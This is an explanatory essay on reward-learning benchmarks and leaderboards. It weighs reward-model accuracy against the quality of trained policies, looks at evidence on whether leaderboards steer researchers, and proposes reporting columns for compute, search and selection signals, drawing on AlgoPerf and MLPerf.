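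Some reward-model errors can help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy initially generates the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, where it can stay for a long time. Training on a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 moves the policy directly toward the best one.

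Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Their measure usually predicted the gain in reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It also has to be recomputed for each policy. This takes little compute compared with a training run, but it means the measure can't give one ranking for all policies.

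### Checking the reasons for a judgment

Some reward models are language models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, someone says that a presentation went badly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its explanation is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on its judgments could learn to use bullet points instead of expressing sympathy.

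Lai and colleagues compared two scores for reward models. Label accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the model picks the right answer. The fidelity score, or F-Score, also requires the model's explanation to agree with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgments, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same label accuracy, 74.1% and 74.7%. But 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices had faulty explanations, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's, so their F-Scores were 44.5 and 30.6. Lai and colleagues also used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Both trained policies collected more and more reward, but on outside tests the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other got worse.

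Across all the reward models used for training, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the policy's average test result, compared with 0.947 for the F-Score. The gaps were similar on RewardBench 2 (0.382 and 0.924) and on a third benchmark.

These correlations are based on seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast. Without it, the figures for HelpSteer3 become about 0.81 and 0.90. With all seven models, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.366 correlation runs from −0.53 to 0.88, so label accuracy could be anything from misleading to very useful.

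The F-Score also depends heavily on one model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and then judged whether other models' explanations agreed with them. It also got the highest F-Score on two of the three benchmarks, as one would expect if the score partly measures resemblance to Gemini. Lai and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 53 examples and found good agreement, but the people used the same kind of reference.

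Their training experiment is better evidence than the correlation. They trained two 14-billion-parameter reward models from the same starting point, rewarding one only for correct choices and the other for correct choices with sound explanations. The two had similar label accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 75.5% and 76.3%, but the policies trained with them averaged 59.4 and 61.7 across eight tests. The 8-billion-parameter versions were even closer in accuracy, at 72.9% and 73.1%, and their policies averaged 57.6 and 59.7.

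### Testing for individual preferences

A general benchmark may also predict badly because it tests for the wrong preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs two accurate, helpful answers, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. Gemini 3 Flash, the best reward model tested, chose correctly about 76% of the time in its best of the three subject areas.

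Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, and compared the rankings with their benchmark's. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalized benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Their claim that the new benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy is too strong, because with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

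As with *R-Align*, a single reward model has a large effect on the PPO correlation. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy of the six but trained the second-best policy, which scored 0.329 against 0.333 for the best. Without it, the correlation would be 0.90. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy, measured over roughly a thousand pairs. Adding pairs would narrow them further, but the correlation would still rest on six models.

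The PPO set-up was also unusual. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and Ma and colleagues trained it with no penalty for drifting from its starting version. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored 0.077, well below the starting model's average of 0.136. A drift penalty might have prevented that drop and changed the ranking.

### What an accuracy table does well

Accuracy tables have practical advantages that would be hard to match with another method. Anyone with one suitable GPU can check an 8-billion-parameter entry in a few minutes, using the same prompts and answers as everyone else. A PPO result depends on the policy, the random seed and many hyperparameters, so two laboratories could test the same reward model and get different scores without either making a mistake. The low correlations with trained policies may partly reflect this noise.

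Theory also supports ranking by accuracy for best-of-n. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, whatever its reward variance, because selection depends only on which answer has the highest score. Match seems to matter less too, because the three Llama-based reward models that trained poor Tulu policies were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's answers. Category scores can also help with specific uses. In the test with 113 reward models, scores in the mathematics category were especially good at predicting best-of-16 results in mathematics and coding.

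The 0.87 correlation is still less informative about small differences between good reward models. Among the nine matched models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result was about 0.71, or about 0.35 without the lowest-scoring one. A lead of one or two points is therefore a weak reason to prefer one reward model to another, even for best-of-n.

A team that wants to train a policy can still use the table to rule out poor candidates. Instead of downloading the leading model, Malik and colleagues advise using its data and methods to train a new reward model from the team's own starting point. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this took them 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, about a twelfth of the compute for one PPO run.

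## Whether leaderboards steer researchers

The advice to train a matched reward model helps only if some teams would otherwise download the top-ranked one. That is a question about people's behavior, so rerunning the methods can't answer it. Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that researchers look at leaderboards. A stronger claim is that leaderboards change what researchers work on and which methods they use. The strongest is that the same researchers would have chosen differently if the table had reported different columns, and table design matters only if this claim is true.

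A survey is enough to show that researchers look at leaderboards, but showing that a table changes their work requires comparing them with similar researchers who saw no table, or one in a different order. Showing that the choice of columns matters also requires keeping the results the same and varying only which quantities the table reports.

### Eight researchers on how they choose models

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for 30 to 45 minutes each. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another field.

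| Point raised in the interviews | Researchers (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Relied mainly on peers to choose a language model | 7 |
| Wanted leaderboards to show cost | 7 |
| Let cost drive the choice of model | 5 |
| Had little or no prior awareness of leaderboards | 5 |
| Used leaderboards to narrow the options | 3 |
| Felt pressure to compare with the state of the art | 3 |

Only the three language-processing researchers felt pressure. They said peer reviewers expect comparisons with the best models available. The researchers in human–computer interaction said their field accepts papers based on older models. Reviewers in systems and privacy look for theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs.

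Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which all eight participants distrusted the rankings but kept using them as rough guides. The paper's own counts are lower. Five participants barely knew about leaderboards, one said they had never checked a ranking, and only three described using one to narrow their options. The paper's chart of themes lists six participants as both distrusting and using the rankings. All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, but the interviewers had shown them examples of both, and at least one participant was seeing leaderboards for the first time.

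The team recruited graduate students and postdoctoral researchers through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and personal contacts. One researcher did all the interviewing and coding, and the team does not claim that the results generalize. The interviews were also about choosing a language model. An engineer choosing between DPO and SimPO faces a different decision and may know far more about the options.

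Leaderboards may still influence researchers who rely on peers, since the colleague who recommends a model may have just looked at one. Researchers who want a cost column also may not act on it. Most entrants on the SNLI leaderboard submitted large models even though the leaderboard reported model size. The column could still help in a situation one participant described, where reviewers in the researcher's field sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used larger models, which an academic budget couldn't cover. If the table showed what those models cost, the researcher would have an easy answer.

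### When a better score is enough

Leaderboards could affect inventors of methods more than users of models. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with people who use benchmarks in research, product development and policy. All three groups found benchmarks useful for measuring relative progress, but only researchers considered a better score enough to call a model good. People in product and policy wanted substantial further testing first. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's term, the "iron rule" of machine learning, for the expectation that researchers justify a new algorithm mainly by showing that it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark.

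This expectation can affect researchers who never visit a public leaderboard, because the results table in an ordinary paper ranks methods the same way. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, makes this point about state-of-the-art claims. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) go further and call computational linguists' interest in such tables an obsession. Their critical essay doesn't measure what linguists would do without the tables.

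Together, these sources give good evidence that researchers have an incentive to score high. It is less clear that this incentive leads them to adopt the top-ranked method. A researcher who needs a new best result has to compare against the leading method, and using it as a baseline is one form of adoption. But the same researcher also has good reason to propose a different method as better.

### Concentration on a few datasets

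If leaderboards draw researchers toward shared targets, research should concentrate on fewer datasets over time. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for this in Papers with Code, a public catalog of machine-learning papers, datasets and results. Their analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets, dataset $i$ has been used $x_i$ times, and the average is $\bar{x}$, the coefficient with a correction for small samples is

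$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

A value of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. If four datasets are used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the double sum is 360 and the average is 25, so the coefficient is 4/3 × 360/800 = 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020.

After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing, where even its direction depended on the details of the analysis. This fits poorly with the interviews, in which only the language researchers felt pressure to match the state of the art. The two studies cover different years and ask different questions, but if competition for rank were the main cause of concentration, one would expect to find it in language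 processing.

The study doesn't identify the cause of the pattern it found. Koch and colleagues offer some possible innocent explanations. Large datasets are expensive, some require data that few institutions have, and researchers need some shared focus to find out whether a benchmark is any good. They also found that datasets introduced by researchers at twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. They suggest that this concentration could let a few institutions shape the research agenda, but say that evidence for this is beyond the paper's scope.

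Researchers can use the same datasets without using the same methods. A hundred teams can test a hundred different methods on ImageNet, the image collection used in the best-known contest in computer vision.

### From learning curves to accuracy tables

Drawing on interviews, archives and publication counts, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarking narrowed the field's methods. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed judging speech-recognition projects by their accuracy on recordings the teams had not seen. In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical method from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. Linguists who favored theory had dismissed such statistical methods as "dumb engineering". DARPA invited five more teams the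 next year, and the statistical method won decisively.

The competition seems to have changed which methods the field took seriously, but it combined the ranking with a grant for the winner and a requirement that every team share its methods. Nobody can tell from this episode how much effect the ranking would have had on its own.

Accounts of these events also differ on what caused what. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), says the 1987 result helped bring on an AI winter, a period of little interest and funding. In Koch and Peterson's account, the funding had already dried up, and DARPA introduced the competitions in response.

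Early machine learning papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Koch and Peterson write that the expectation of such graphs encouraged researchers to develop methods that needed little data, and that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced the graphs. In an invented example, method P reaches 80% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 90% with 100,000, while method Q reaches 60% and 92%. A learning curve shows that P is better for anyone with little data, but a table with only a final accuracy column shows just that Q is two points ahead.

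Koch and Peterson don't compare groups of researchers who differed only in which display they used, so their work doesn't establish whether dropping the graphs made researchers care less about data. If it did, that would directly support the claim about columns. But the loss of interest could have come first. As large datasets became available, fewer people needed to economize on examples, and authors may have dropped the graphs because readers no longer asked for them.

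They counted publications from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013 while work on other methods stayed flat. They blame benchmarking in part, because a researcher who has to beat the best score is safest making a small change to the current leader. They also emphasize graphics chips, large datasets and technology companies' money. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, had nearly the same design as a network from 1989. Its developers' key step was training it on graphics chips, which allowed them to use 60 million parameters instead of the older network's 10,000.

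*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, another account of this history, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favored large networks. These networks were hard to interpret, which made them harder to judge in other ways, so researchers relied more on benchmarks. Because each influenced the other, we can't tell from this history what effect a compute column would have had in 2012. AlexNet's lead was so large that it might have persuaded people even with one.

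### Contests with and without a leaderboard

An experiment can separate a leaderboard's effect from the effects of the money and events around it. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. In theory, seeing a strong rival on a public leaderboard could lead a team to give up, or it could show the team how much more work it needs to do.

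Lemus and Marshall fitted an economic model to 57 Kaggle contests, which had an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. In the model, a team weighs the cost of another submission against the expected benefit, then submits again or quits. They used the model to simulate the contests with the leaderboard hidden, and estimated that showing it increased the number of submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7% on average. Showing the leaderboard helped more in contests where submissions were expensive relative to the prize, because teams in those contests tended to quit too early without it.

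These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so the two economists also ran an experiment. They set up 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half to have a public leaderboard, which let them test whether the leaderboard itself caused the difference. It again increased the number of submissions and the top score.

In the economic model, each score is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the team's ability. A leaderboard can therefore raise the top score only by changing how many attempts teams make and which teams keep submitting. Stronger teams made most of the extra submissions. Hyperparameter search also raises the top score by taking the best of many attempts, so a leaderboard may encourage some of the search that it doesn't show.

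The experiment compared having a leaderboard with having none. It shows that people who have already entered a contest try harder when they can see the scores. It doesn't test whether researchers choose a different topic or method because of a table, or whether they would respond to a different set of columns.

Kaggle normally awards the whole prize according to the final ranking. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) found, using both a model and a randomized trial, that making prizes depend on what happens during the contest can significantly improve the results. Contestants evidently respond to how prizes are awarded. But those prizes are money, and a new leaderboard column offers researchers nothing comparable unless reviewers, employers or users care about it.

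*Leaps in Innovation* analyzes 25,898 attempts in Kaggle contests. After a large jump in performance, teams submitted entries at a higher rate early in contests, and scores improved from then on. This is consistent with people reacting to the top of the table, but the data are observational. A jump may also happen when someone discovers an easier way to solve the problem, and later scores could then rise even if the ranking had no effect.

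### Citations and rival explanations

A direct test of adoption would measure how reaching first place affects a method's later use, while citation studies provide only indirect evidence. *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables* (2018) reports a search for "semantic segmentation", the task of labeling every pixel in an image, on two academic search engines. The first 50 results from each engine included only seven papers from a prominent leaderboard for that task, so a place on the leaderboard evidently didn't guarantee that people would find a paper. However, this was a single query, and new papers have had little time to collect citations.

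William Yang Wang and colleagues collected more than 8,000 papers that influential accounts had shared on Twitter between December 2018 and October 2023, and matched each with a paper of the same year and venue on a similar topic. The shared papers had median citation counts two to three times as high as the matched papers. The matching makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show that sharing caused the extra citations, because the account holders may have picked papers that would have done well anyway. A new top score on a leaderboard could even explain both the sharing and the citations, in which case social media would be spreading news of the leaderboard rather than acting as a separate influence.

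Methods can also spread for other reasons, which predict different patterns of adoption.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Available code | Use rises when a library adds the method, whatever its rank |
| Simplicity | Of two methods with equal scores, the one with fewer parts spreads further |
| Compute | Small teams choose cheap methods even when expensive ones rank higher |
| Peer networks | Colleagues adopt the same method, while outsiders who see the same table do not |
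| Laboratory prestige | A method from a famous laboratory spreads even from second place |

There is some evidence for each. DARPA required its contestants to share their methods, which made the winning method easier to copy. Developers chose DPO and GRPO largely because they were simpler or needed less compute. Most participants in the interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues followed their peers, and some defaulted to well-known companies. Datasets from twelve institutions account for most dataset uses, which suggests that prestige matters too, although wealthy institutions can also afford to build better datasets.

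These causes are hard to separate from rank because they tend to occur alongside it. A famous laboratory with plenty of compute is also likely to release usable code and reach the top of the table. Near-ties can help separate them. If two methods finish 0.1 points apart, and retraining them with new random seeds typically moves their scores by 2 points, luck largely decides which comes first. Across many such pairs, the winners and runners-up should be similar in simplicity, code and prestige. If the winners still became more common than the runners-up as baselines, library defaults and steps in training recipes, their rank would be the likely cause.

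Researchers would have to choose the pairs carefully. Developers may keep tuning a new method until it narrowly beats the old leader, so the higher-ranked method in a close pair would tend to be newer, and people might adopt it because it is newer. Researchers could avoid this problem by using pairs from competitions in which all the teams submitted before seeing the results.

### The closure of Papers with Code

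Papers with Code, a site that Facebook AI Research curated with the machine-learning community, closed in 2025. Anyone could add results to it, and by June 2021 it listed 4,384 datasets and associated about 60,000 papers with them. A study could use the closure as a natural experiment by comparing tasks that had a well-maintained leaderboard on the site with tasks that had none. If leaderboards steer researchers, the choice of methods and baselines should have changed more for the tasks that lost one.

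It isn't clear that the closure changed anyone's choice of method, and an effect would be hard to detect. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) notes that leaderboards on such platforms were often incomplete or missing and typically depended on manual updates. Some researchers may have stopped using them before the site closed. The site also helped people find papers and datasets, so losing it could have affected their work for reasons unrelated to ranking.

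Researchers could also turn to other tables, such as those on the website Wizwand, which lists the leading method and its score for each dataset but has no column for cost. A study would also need a new source of data, because Papers with Code was itself one of the main records of which datasets researchers used.

Even a clear effect would show only what happens when every column disappears at once. AlpacaEval's change of ranking column in 2024 is a better way to study columns, because the models and their answers stayed the same and only the order changed. A study could compare downloads and citations of the models that rose with those of the models that fell. The maintainers made the change to correct a known bias toward long answers, though, so readers may have responded to that explanation as well as to the new order.

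### Hardt's defense of rankings

If leaderboards do steer researchers, the harm depends on whether the rankings are wrong. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study comparing benchmarks to elections, has argued that rankings can be surprisingly reliable. According to Quanta Magazine, he also believes that benchmarks are broken but fixable, and he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend locking test data away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and repeatedly competed on the same data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' case, including narrow research goals, gaming, and results that don't carry over to real use.

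*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* defends benchmarks by arguing that their main scientific product is rankings rather than scores, because rankings can stay the same when scores change. An image classifier's accuracy may change considerably on a new dataset, even a similar one, but models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other datasets too. Researchers tested this by building ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order.

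Kaggle contests provide some support. They score each submission on two separate parts of the test data, and only one score is public during the contest. In Lemus and Marshall's sample, the correlation between the public and private scores was 0.99, despite thousands of submissions per contest. Very weak entries probably raise that figure. At the top, where small differences matter, the eventual winner was among the public top three in about 79% of the contests.

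Evidence for language models is similar. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places scores from many benchmarks on a common scale. Capability estimates based on benchmarks that AI laboratories had optimized for were only 0.12 units higher than estimates based on other benchmarks, not much more than the gap expected between random groups of benchmarks. This suggests that targeting a benchmark doesn't inflate scores much on average. The average could still be small if one developer gamed the tests more than the rest, and a ranking changes only when some developers gain more than others.

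Hardt's evidence is a good answer to the complaint that a ranking reflects the peculiarities of one dataset. It also helps rule out luck, because a lucky random seed on ImageNet wouldn't help a design that someone retrains on ImageNot. A researcher who follows such a ranking learns something real about which designs are more accurate.

The defense doesn't resolve the complaint about hidden compute and tuning requirements. Suppose methods A, B and C from the earlier invented example all score 20 points lower on a new dataset and each needs as much compute as before. Their order is unchanged, but a team with 50 GPU-hours still has to choose C, the only one it can run. Similarly, a method that needs 50 tuning runs to win on one dataset may win on the next one too, but only for a team that can do another 50 runs.

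Rankings in reward learning have also been less stable than those on ImageNet. SimPO went from last to first in Li's comparison when the model was larger, and the top reward models on RewardBench produced worse policies than some ranked below them. Smaller gaps between methods may partly explain this. ImageNet-era designs span years of large improvements, whereas DPO and its closest rivals are often only a point or two apart, so a new seed, model or dataset can reverse their order.

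## What a reward-learning benchmark should report

A reward-learning benchmark can still rank methods by score, as long as it also gives readers the figures they need to choose a method other than the top one. The table below lists eight proposed columns. Its right-hand side distinguishes researchers' own proposals from inferences based on their results.

| Column | What it reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
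| Score | Average over at least five new training runs, with a 95% interval | Inference from the studies of random seeds |
| Search | Configurations tried, ranges searched, and expected score after 1, 5 and 20 configurations | Proposal by Dodge and colleagues |
| Selection signal | What the team measured to choose settings and saved versions, and whether it consulted the true reward | Inference from Hussenot and colleagues, and from Chiang and colleagues |
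| Training compute | GPU-hours on a named chip, for one run and for the whole search | Proposal by Schwartz and colleagues |
| Inference compute | Time and tokens per request on the organizer's hardware | Proposal by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky |
| Feedback | Type, number of judgments and hours of human work | Inference from the BASALT results |
| Engineering | Hours to build the system, hours per new task, and any task-specific code | Inference from the BASALT results |
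| Policy (reward models only) | Each policy trained with the reward model, and its score before and after | Inference from Malik and colleagues |

### Defining the units

The score should come from new runs with the chosen settings, using random seeds that played no part in the search. For $n$ runs with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

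where $t$ is about 2.78 for five runs. A standard deviation of 0.5 points then gives an interval of ±0.6. Some of the researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed asked for such intervals, so that they could tell real differences in rank from noise.

The search count should include every configuration a team started, even those it stopped early. If the team drew configurations at random and kept a log, the score-by-budget estimator can supply the expected scores. Baselines should have the same entries as new methods. Timmer and colleagues label each result in their dataset as a baseline, a proposed method or a variation of one, and their two annotators agreed on nearly all the labels in a trial batch of five papers. If a leaderboard showed these labels with the search counts, readers could see when a team had tried 50 configurations of its own method and one of DPO.

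The selection signal covers every choice a team made by looking at results, including when to stop training. A team that used the true reward for any of these choices should also publish the score it gets when it makes them using a signal that users would have.

Feedback hours should include labels that people made before training began, such as the 82,000 image labels used by the winning BASALT entry in 2021. Judgments from a language model should be counted separately, since they use compute instead of people's time. Engineering by AI agents should also be counted separately, with its cost listed beside the human hours.

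The policy column takes the most compute to fill. Testing the ten highest-ranked reward models with three policies each would take about 23,000 GPU-hours if each PPO run used as much compute as Malik and colleagues' runs.

### The table for methods A, B and C

The table below extends the invented example of methods A, B and C. It keeps their scores and treats each method's original GPU-hours as the compute used for a single training run.

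| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 82.0 ± 0.6 | 81.0 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 0.6 |
| Configurations tried | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected score after 1 configuration | 76.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Expected score after 5 configurations | 79.7 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| Selection signal | True reward | Held-out comparisons | Held-out comparisons |
| Score without using the true reward | 79.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 |
| GPU-hours for one run | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
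| GPU-hours for the search | 40,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Inference time per action | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Feedback | 1,200 comparisons, 10 hours | 1,200 comparisons, 10 hours | 1,200 comparisons, 10 hours |
| Engineering hours per new task | 10 | 10 | 40 |

A company should choose A if it has 40,000 GPU-hours and a simulator of its task with a reward it trusts. A company with as much compute but no such reward would get 79 from A and 81 from B, so it should choose B. B also suits a team with 2,000 GPU-hours, which could try ten configurations of B and expect 81, or one of A and expect 76.

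A university group with 200 GPU-hours is better off with C. It could run one configuration of B, with an expected score of 77.5, or five of C, which would use only 100 GPU-hours and score 79. Without the search columns, B looks like the obvious choice for this group, because one run takes exactly 200 GPU-hours and the table lists B at 81. But C takes 30 more hours of engineering per task, so a group with four tasks would spend 120 extra hours to gain 1.5 points on each.

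Someone with a task much like the benchmark could skip the search and copy the published settings. A would then take 2,000 GPU-hours and might still score 82, depending on how well the settings carry over to the new task.

A's lead over B is probably real even though their intervals overlap, because the gap between their averages is 1.0 ± 0.7, which excludes zero. A leaderboard should print the interval for the gap between neighboring entries, because readers tend to treat overlapping intervals as a tie.

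### Checking the entries

Some of these figures are easy to check and others depend entirely on the team's honesty.

| Check | Entries |
|---|---|
| The organizer measures it | Score, inference compute, and a policy's score after training with a given reward model |
| Someone reruns the submitted code | Compute for one run, expected score at each search budget, the effect of the stated selection signal, and task-specific code |
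| The team declares it | Configurations actually tried, any earlier look at the true reward, feedback hours and engineering hours |

Rerunning a submission can't show how many configurations the team tried, but organizers can draw new configurations from the team's published ranges and report the score reached after trying five or twenty. This is more useful to adopters than the team's own count because it estimates how much searching they would have to do. A team may have needed 500 runs to find good ranges, but adopters can start from those ranges. Organizers can also repeat the search on a task the team hasn't seen, which would test whether the ranges suit other problems and expose a system that relies on task-specific scripts.

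### AlgoPerf's two tuning rules

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, already requires entrants to account for part of their tuning. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes its purpose as finding general-purpose algorithms that speed up training on new problems. Each task combines a dataset, a model, a target score and a time limit, and the algorithm that reaches the target fastest does best. Entrants can change the training algorithm but not the model, and the batch size is the only setting they may fix separately for each task.

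Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the first competition, which had two leaderboards with different rules:

- **External tuning.** The entrant supplies ranges for the hyperparameters, and these must be the same for every task. The organizers draw five configurations, train with each, and keep the fastest time. They repeat this five times with new random seeds and take the median.
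- **Self-tuning.** The entrant supplies one procedure with nothing left to set. It can use fixed settings or adjust them as it trains, but any time it spends on tuning counts as training time. The time limit is three times as long.

Ten teams submitted 18 algorithms. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning and trained about 28% faster than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning and was about 8% faster than that leaderboard's own baseline. The organizers also scored Schedule-Free AdamW as an external-tuning entry, and it would have placed eighth. It was still about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, and it used one machine while the baseline used five in parallel. A team with a single machine would therefore have had good reason to choose it despite its rank.

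Neither rule counts the runs that entrants made before submitting. The organizers also tested entries on modified versions of some tasks, which they kept secret until the entries were final, to discourage entrants from fitting their algorithms to the known tasks. Without these tests, only two entries on the external-tuning leaderboard would have traded places. Because the secret versions took so much work to design and run, the organizers recommended replacing them with one or two ordinary tasks. They acknowledged that the secret tests may have deterred entrants from overfitting, an effect the final rankings couldn't show.

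The updated benchmark gives direct evidence for including a column with scores at several search budgets. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 random configurations of each of four algorithms on nine tasks. The scores below are average speeds relative to the time limit, so 2 means reaching the target in half the time allowed. A configuration failed if it averaged 0.2 or less.

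| Algorithm | Configurations that failed | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo had the highest expected score with five or fewer configurations to try. NAdamW had the best single configuration, and Muon was far ahead when tuned separately for each task. The failure rates depend partly on the ranges the team chose to search, and some of the times are projections for runs that hadn't reached the target. Even so, a leaderboard with one search budget would have shown at most one of these three results.

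The 2026 leaderboard also shows why entrants should publish their code. An entry named AdEMAMix came second, but its distinctive component was set to warm up over 500,000 steps, and no task ran for much more than 113,000. The component stayed almost inactive, so the entry behaved like well-tuned AdamW, the standard algorithm. A version that did use the component came twelfth out of 13. Anyone who adopted AdEMAMix because it came second would have chosen it for a feature that contributed almost nothing to that result.

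### MLPerf's divisions and its review by competitors

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares computer systems rather than learning methods. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes its two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains a mathematically equivalent model by the same procedure and can change only a short list of hyperparameters. In one benchmark from the v5.1 round, for example, AMD could adjust the batch size, the learning rate and the warm-up length. The open division allows other models and training procedures but keeps the dataset and the quality measure. Submitters to the open division must document how they depart from the closed rules, and *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) warns that open entries are generally not comparable with closed entries or with each other.

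The organizers limited tuning because they didn't want to penalize companies that couldn't afford a long search. After everyone has submitted, a company can also adopt a competitor's hyperparameters and resubmit, as long as it changes nothing else. Several entries improved this way in the first two rounds. This rule removes part of the advantage of a large search budget without anyone having to measure that budget.

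The rules also account for luck. Entrants run each benchmark several times, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organizers adjust results that reached the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference version with the same hyperparameters. The page gives rough margins of error of 2.5% for image benchmarks and 5% for the others, and links each closed-division result to its code.

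In MLPerf, competitors do much of the checking. Under the May 2024 submission rules, each entrant must review at least one other entry. An objection must cite the relevant lines of code and the rule they break. If the entrants can't agree, they vote. When an entry fails review, its submitter can move it to the open division or withdraw it. Companies may vote on their own entries because the rules rely on balancing competing interests instead of excluding them.

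A reward-learning benchmark could borrow the closed and open divisions. Its closed division would fix the starting model, the feedback and the selection signal, and hide the true reward, so that the ranking compared learning methods. Its open division would accept scripts, extra labels and any other method. In BASALT, GoUp's detectors and scripts would have competed in the open division, and the closed division could have compared the two preference-learning teams with the imitation baseline on equal terms. Review by competitors would be harder to copy, because university groups usually can't spare engineers to read a rival's code. Most of the 24 organizations that MLCommons counted in its June 2026 training round were companies that sell hardware or computing services and have the engineers to do it.

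### What checklists have achieved

Academic conferences have mostly relied on asking authors to share their code and data. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for papers submitted in 2019. *REFORMS* (2023) reports that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them, and that over 75% did after the checklist was introduced, even though sharing remained optional. The rise is large, but comparing two years can't separate the checklist's effect from a general trend toward sharing code.

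Authors were less forthcoming about uncertainty. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 36% of the 2019 submissions marked error bars as not applicable to their results. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper.

Dodge and colleagues introduced the checklist for language-processing conferences in the same paper as their score-by-budget curve. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) explains that authors had to say whether their paper included each item, such as the number of parameters, but did not have to include it. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences didn't publish them, so later readers couldn't use them to compare methods. In a leaderboard column, authors enter the number itself, and readers can see who left it blank.

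Audits suggest that voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. *REFORMS* cites an analysis of 400 papers from leading conferences in which no paper met all the reproducibility criteria and papers typically met 20 to 30% of them. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) checks 168 papers for items including the tuning budget. Such an audit can show whether a paper reports a budget, but not whether the reported budget is accurate.

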